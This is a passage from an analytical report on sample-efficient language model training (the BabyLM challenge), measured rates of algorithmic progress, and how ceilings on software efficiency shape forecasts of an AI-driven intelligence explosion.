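The most successful methods have mainly changed the prediction task. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, learns to predict the next word and to fill in words hidden in the middle of a text. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track also filled in hidden words, but changed which words it hid as training went on. Hiding different words on each pass turns one sentence into many exercises, so these methods also get more from the same text by computing on it repeatedly.

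Some results are close to human scores. One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences, only one of which is grammatical, and a model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Individual people choose the grammatical sentence a little under 90% of the time, and the best models trained on 100 million words come within a few percentage points of that. In the first round, some entries did better than leading large models on tests of grammar and language understanding.

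But recognising correct grammar is a small part of what a child can do with language. A three-year-old who has heard between 6 and 21 million words can hold a conversation and follow new instructions. Choshen and colleagues say it is still hard to get models of this size to learn a new task from examples in their context. BabyLM shows that models can learn much of grammar from a human amount of text, but most of their other abilities still lag far behind.

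Child-like methods have helped less than changes to the prediction task. Entries in the 2023 BabyLM Challenge gained little from presenting text in order from simple to difficult. One participant in the 2024 round was more favourable, writing in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* that some inspiration from human language learning can help, as can recombining the data in new ways.

The organisers added an interaction track in 2025. According to the call for papers by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), it was meant to encourage research on models that learn from a teacher that adapts its material to them. The teacher could be a larger model with no limit on its own training data. It could write text for the student or score the student's attempts, but its text counted towards the student's word limit, and the student couldn't have access to the teacher's internal probabilities.

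None of the interaction entries beat the models in the ordinary 100-million-word track, and none of those trained on text and images beat the organisers' baselines. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reached a similarly negative conclusion about training on dialogue and about reinforcement learning inspired by child development.

These failures are weak evidence against social learning in people. There were few entries, and such small models may be unable to use help that a child could. A parent who notices what a child has misunderstood also provides much more help than a scalar reward or an extra paragraph does. But the results show that adding a teacher doesn't automatically make a learner efficient.

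For 2026, the organisers merged the interaction and image tracks into the two ordinary ones and added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. They scheduled the workshop for late October in Budapest.

### The cost of chosen and taught data

Developers can write clearer explanations, label images directly or let a model request the examples it needs, all without copying the brain's algorithm. The sevenfold value of a direct label falls within the 3- to 300-fold range that Forethought gives for better data, but one experiment on naming objects provides little evidence about the rest of that range.

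But somebody has to produce the data. In the threshold problem, a teacher who doesn't know the threshold must first ask ten questions, so teaching the first student takes twelve examples in all. The saving comes with later students, who need only two each. Good teaching material for machines may likewise take expensive experts or a lot of compute to prepare, but developers can reuse it for every model they train afterwards. A direct label that replaces seven ordinary utterances saves money only if it costs less than seven times as much as one utterance.

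Examples chosen to suit one learner are harder to reuse, because the best choice changes as the learner improves. Choosing them also takes compute. Suppose a model reads ten candidate passages to find the most informative one to train on. Reading takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token and training about 6, so each token of training requires 26 FLOP per parameter instead of 6. The selection saves compute only if it reduces the training data by a factor of more than 4.3. If a model a tenth as large does the reading, the total falls to 8, and the selection only has to cut the training data by more than a quarter.

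Learning by acting can be slow. A programming system can test an idea in seconds by running the code, but a robot has to wait for the physical world to respond. A simulator accurate enough to replace the world may need a lot of compute. A laboratory experiment can take months, even if the learner chose it well.

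## What measured software progress says about the room left

AI training software has improved quickly for more than a decade, and several groups have tried to measure the rate. The rate alone can't show how much room is left, because growth can be equally steady with two orders of magnitude remaining or sixteen. But whether the gains can continue depends partly on what produced them.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

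Nearly all the estimates measure how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to 3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses this figure. In 2025 Ho and colleagues made a second estimate from benchmark scores and got 6 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50 across model families.

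The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, found faster progress from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median line shows the compute needed falling 16-fold a year. An average across levels, weighted by the author's judgement, gives a 60-fold fall. MIRI expects the compute needed to fall about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

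Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI newsletter is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The estimate includes post-training, in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoner. The table shows how long each rate, held constant, would take to use up Forethought's 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

| Estimate | Gain per year | OOMs per year | Years to gain 6 OOMs | Years to gain 16 OOMs |
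|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7 times | 0.43 | 14 | 37 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 0.78 | 8 | 21 |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10 times | 1.0 | 6 | 16 |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 1.2 | 5 | 13 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 1.8 | 3 | 9 |

Both methods have serious weaknesses. Lines fitted through record-setting models depend on very few points. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. The statistical method assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date, which Ho admits is false. One critic calculated that this error could make the true rate as much as nine times slower than Ho's estimate. The uncertainty has hardly shrunk since, and *The Closing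 Window* (August 2026) still gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year.

There is less evidence about room upwards, which is what Forethought's 6 to 16 OOMs describe. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* compares Qwen models that took the same compute to train, and estimates how much extra compute the older model would have needed to match the newer one. The estimates range from a factor of about 1 to 10 per year, with higher values over longer periods. This is roughly the range of the downward estimates, but it comes from only a few comparisons of one developer's models.

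### Better data and larger training runs

Ho doubts that better algorithms alone could produce gains this large. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10 times a year would make the later methods about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. He thinks most of the gain probably came from better data. Developers used to train on nearly raw web text, but now they filter it heavily, pay experts to write new text, and have other models produce text aimed at the abilities they want.

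Training a model on text from a larger one can make progress look faster than it is, because researchers usually count only the compute used to train the new model, not the larger one. Ho isn't sure that data can explain all the measured progress, though, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic text still find very fast progress.

If better data explains most of the measured gain, past progress is a poor guide to the upper limit on learning efficiency. Distillation stops helping once the student model matches its teacher, and filtering once little bad text remains. But models can sometimes produce better data than they learned from. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go by training on games it played against itself, which could count as progress in data or in algorithms.

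Ho's other explanation is that a few innovations help more as training runs grow. In experiments, for example, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. If that pattern held while training compute grew 3.6-fold a year, the advantage would rise by about 70% a year without any new inventions. The experiments stopped at 1e18 FLOP, but if the trends continued to 1e23 FLOP, modern methods would be more than 20,000 times as efficient as the old design, mostly because of the transformer and the better balance of parameters and data found with Chinchilla.

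Software headroom is the progress still possible with a fixed stock of chips, and gains that appear only when training runs grow would stop if the runs stopped growing. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds that compute explains most progress at the frontier. Compute there grew by close to 5,000 times, while shared algorithmic improvements raised efficiency by only 7.5 times, or 0.9 orders of magnitude. Developers differed by up to 61 times in the compute they needed for the same ability, so a weak developer could gain almost 2 orders of magnitude by copying the best one, but the best developer would gain nothing that way.

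### Byrnes's breakdown

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, Byrnes tried to separate the sources of progress. He says he isn't an expert in training language models, and several of his numbers are guesses.

| Source of progress | Byrnes's estimate | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm, beyond the transformer and the Chinchilla correction | Probably less than 10 times since 2018 | Unknown |
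| Methods that make long contexts practical | Important, but he has no number | Unknown |
| Fitting the program to particular chips | Perhaps 3 to 20 times for a fixed setup | Chips can't be busy more than 100% of the time, and a number takes at least one bit |
| Better data | Large, but he has no number for training | The quality of the experts, teachers and automatic checks available |
| New kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning | He doesn't count it as efficiency | Unknown |

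A gain of 10 times since 2018 is only about 30% a year. At that rate, a gain of 6 orders of magnitude would take 53 years, and 16 would take 140. Fitting programs better to chips would add even less. According to figures from one reader, large training runs between 2019 and 2025 used 30% to 55% of their chips' peak speed, so perfect use would bring only another factor of 2 or 3.

Byrnes checked his breakdown against nanochat, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It trains a model about as good as GPT-2 for $73, while the original cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the program to the chips and 8 from better data. Excluding hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9 times a year. Over the same period, a rate of 2.7 times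 a year would have produced a saving of about 1,000-fold, and 10 times a year would have produced 10 million-fold. But nanochat is one project with a simple design, and it isn't necessarily the cheapest way to match GPT-2.

Readers objected that the study behind Byrnes's first estimate tested only six innovations, whereas recent models use dozens more. One of these, an optimiser called Muon, might double efficiency by itself. Byrnes first guessed a 3- to 5-fold gain from the learning algorithm, and raised this to 10-fold after such comments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the cost of running a model of given quality falls threefold a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, and treats this as consistent with the rate for training. Byrnes argues that this comparison is misleading. He thinks the fall comes mostly from distilling ever-better large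 models into small ones, and that the two rates match by coincidence.

A commenter on LessWrong held a more extreme view. He defined algorithmic improvement narrowly, as a better recipe for getting what is in a given body of data into a model, and argued that there has been almost none and won't be much in future. He attributed past progress to better data and a willingness to run larger experiments. Chess and Go models with only 50 million parameters match good human players because their data suits the task so well. His view implies that better algorithms can contribute perhaps 1 OOM at most and that the rest must come from data, which he thought nobody knew how to improve at scale. Kim and colleagues' fivefold saving on a fixed set of text suggests that "almost none" is too strong, although they used a lot of compute to get it.

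Small gains in language models needn't mean that all software has little room to improve. Byrnes thinks researchers usually get close to the best efficiency for a given approach quite soon, and he expects the large gains to come from a different approach, closer to the brain's. His breakdown is therefore evidence that language models may be near their limit, at least in the core algorithm, but it doesn't show how much an approach nobody has found yet could save.

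### A ceiling in a growth model

If AI systems did all AI research, better software would produce more research, which would produce still better software. Forecasters who model this feedback need a ceiling on how good software can get. In the standard growth equation that Forethought uses, software can become infinitely good in a finite time. Davidson and Houlden prevent that by making research less productive as software nears its limit.

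They describe productivity with a number r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each time software doubles, the next doubling takes

current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

where p, set at 0.3, measures how much extra researchers speed up the work. Progress accelerates while r is above 1 and slows once it falls below 1. The model lowers r by the same amount after every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit.

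In a run with their median inputs, software doubles every 3 months before ASARA. ASARA makes this 8 times as fast, so the first doubling takes 0.375 months, or about 11 days. The starting value of r is 1.2. The limit is 11 years' worth of recent AI progress away. Half of that progress comes from software, so one year of AI progress corresponds to two years of software progress, or eight doublings. The limit is therefore 88 doublings away.

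The second doubling takes 0.375 × 2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1)), or 0.362 months. After each doubling, r falls by 1.2/88, or about 0.014. Repeating these steps gives the rest of the run.

| Doublings so far | r | Days for the next doubling | Months elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 11 | 0 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 9 | 4.7 |
| 24 (3 years of AI progress) | 0.87 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 35 | 0.72 | 17 | 11.7 |
| 49 | 0.53 | 94 | 29 |

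The first year brings about 4.4 years of progress. After 29 months, software is improving no faster than it did before ASARA, although it has covered only 56% of the distance to the limit. The model therefore assumes a gradual slowdown that begins well before software reaches the limit. Davidson and Houlden say this assumption could be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse much earlier if further gains need huge experiments, or they might hold up until software is within an order of magnitude of the limit.

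Changing only the limit gives these results:

| Distance to the limit (years of AI progress) | Months to make 3 years of progress | Progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.3 | 3.4 years |
| 11 | 7.3 | 4.4 years |
| 16 | 6.9 | 5.2 years |
| No limit | 6.2 | Infinite after 11 months |

With any of these limits, the run makes 3 years of progress within a year, but it makes 10 years of progress in that time only if there is no limit. If r starts higher, at 3.6, 10 years of progress takes less than three months even with the limit still at 11 years.

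Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different inputs and found a 57% chance of at least 3 years of progress within one year and an 18% chance of at least 10. A reader of the paper who varied the inputs found that the ceiling lowers the chance of 3 years by only 5 to 10 percentage points. Removing the ceiling raises the chance of 10 years to about 60%. If r instead stays constant until software reaches the ceiling, the chance of 10 years is about 33%, so the gradual slowdown before that point accounts for much of the ceiling's effect. When Davidson raised the maximum software gain beyond the brain from 10 to 16 OOMs, the chance of 3 years barely changed, while the chance of 10 rose by roughly 10 percentage points.

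These tests probably understate the ceiling's importance, because they keep the starting value of r fixed. Davidson and Houlden first estimated r at 1.7, then lowered it to 1.2 because they expected about 3 OOMs of progress before 2030, out of roughly 10 remaining. If only 5 OOMs remained, the same correction would reduce r to about 0.7, and progress would slow from the start.

The estimate of r also depends on the measured rate of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites headcount growth at AI companies of roughly 140% a year, or 1.26 doublings. If headcount is a proxy for research effort, software that improves by a factor of 2.7 a year gives an r of about 1.1, and a factor of 10 gives 2.6. Byrnes's 30% a year for the learning algorithm alone gives only 0.3. This rough calculation attributes all software gains to researchers, including those from larger training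 runs and more compute for experiments, so the higher figures are probably too high when compute is fixed.

Other forecasting models treat limits in a similar way. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, has a parameter that slows the growth of software efficiency as it approaches a maximum. Users can set this parameter to fit their own beliefs. The justification for it is that many standard algorithms already run as fast as is provably possible. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that GATE and an earlier model by Davidson both turn research effort into software efficiency with a growth equation like Forethought's. That equation has no ceiling, so any limit in these forecasts is an added assumption.

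### Erdil and Barnett's estimate

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect a much smaller gain from automated research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they suggest that the feedback loop could end after less than one order of magnitude of improvement if computer hardware stays fixed. They argue that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need compute. If more ideas can't easily make up for fewer experiments, millions of extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results.

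To show how strong this effect might be, they cite the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which is about 0.7. A value below 1 means that adding only one of the two eventually stops raising output. They also point out that, of the software fields they compared, AI has had the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest software progress. Better programming tools have already automated parts of research without dramatically speeding it up. They consider all this evidence low quality and don't rule out a much longer feedback loop.

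Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He couldn't work out where "less than an order of magnitude" came from, so he reconstructed the argument with a standard formula for output. Let ρ measure how easily ideas and compute can replace each other, with lower values meaning less easily. If both matter equally and compute is fixed, an unlimited number of researchers can speed up progress by at most

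0.5^(1/ρ)

An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which gives a maximum of about 6 times the present pace. That maximum depends heavily on ρ, since a ρ of −0.2 gives 32 times and a ρ of −0.1 gives 1,024 times.

A maximum speed doesn't determine the total gain, because slow progress can continue for a long time. But we can estimate when the burst would end using Davidson and Houlden's median inputs. Each doubling of software cuts the pace by about 16% if research effort stays the same, so a sixfold speed-up would be gone after about ten doublings. That is 3 OOMs of software as they measure it, or a little over a year of ordinary AI progress. It is more than Erdil and Barnett's figure but far less than 6 to 16 OOMs.

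Davidson thinks compute is less of a bottleneck than manufacturing data suggest. More efficient algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, and the manufacturing data don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster. Training runs have also grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers can run fewer experiments near the size of the largest models than they could ten years ago. Software progress hasn't slowed despite this. He puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, and gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year.

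Erdil and Barnett's bottleneck would limit how far software could improve before developers need more chips. It would make a software-only explosion short, but improvement could resume as the supply of chips grew. The bottleneck therefore doesn't imply that the best possible software is only one order of magnitude better than today's.

### The largest gains on record

Forethought's range also looks large compared with past gains in efficiency. The table shows some of the best-documented cases from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), along with nanochat and the cost of transistors.

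| What became cheaper | Gain (OOMs) | Years | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A transistor, 1969 to 2005 | About 8 | 36 | 0.22 |
| Training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy, 2012 to 2019 | 1.6 | 7 | 0.23 |
| Matching GPT-2 with nanochat, after removing cheaper hardware | 2 | 7 | 0.29 |
| Training compute to match GPT-2, Epoch AI's estimate | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |

The largest software gain in the table is 2 OOMs, while the bottom of Forethought's range is 6. Progress on some games was briefly faster. The compute needed to train a system for the video game Dota halved every 25 days, but over too short a period to produce a long trend. The 2.7-fold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found would amount to 4.7 OOMs between 2012 and 2023. But they estimated the yearly gain by fitting a line through models of very different ability, and much of it may reflect the transformer's growing advantage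 in larger runs.

Transistors show that a technology can improve by more than 6 OOMs over decades of work. They don't make 16 OOMs look likely, since that would be the same gain twice over. Engineers could also keep making transistors smaller, whereas nobody has identified a single quantity in learning algorithms that can keep improving like that.

Algorithms outside AI have improved at very uneven rates. Eth and Davidson cite a survey of how efficiently many classes of algorithm handle large amounts of data, covering several decades of work. Close to half of the classes had seen essentially no improvement. Around a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years on average, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year. Learning algorithms have clearly improved, but the survey can't be used to predict when an algorithm will stop improving.
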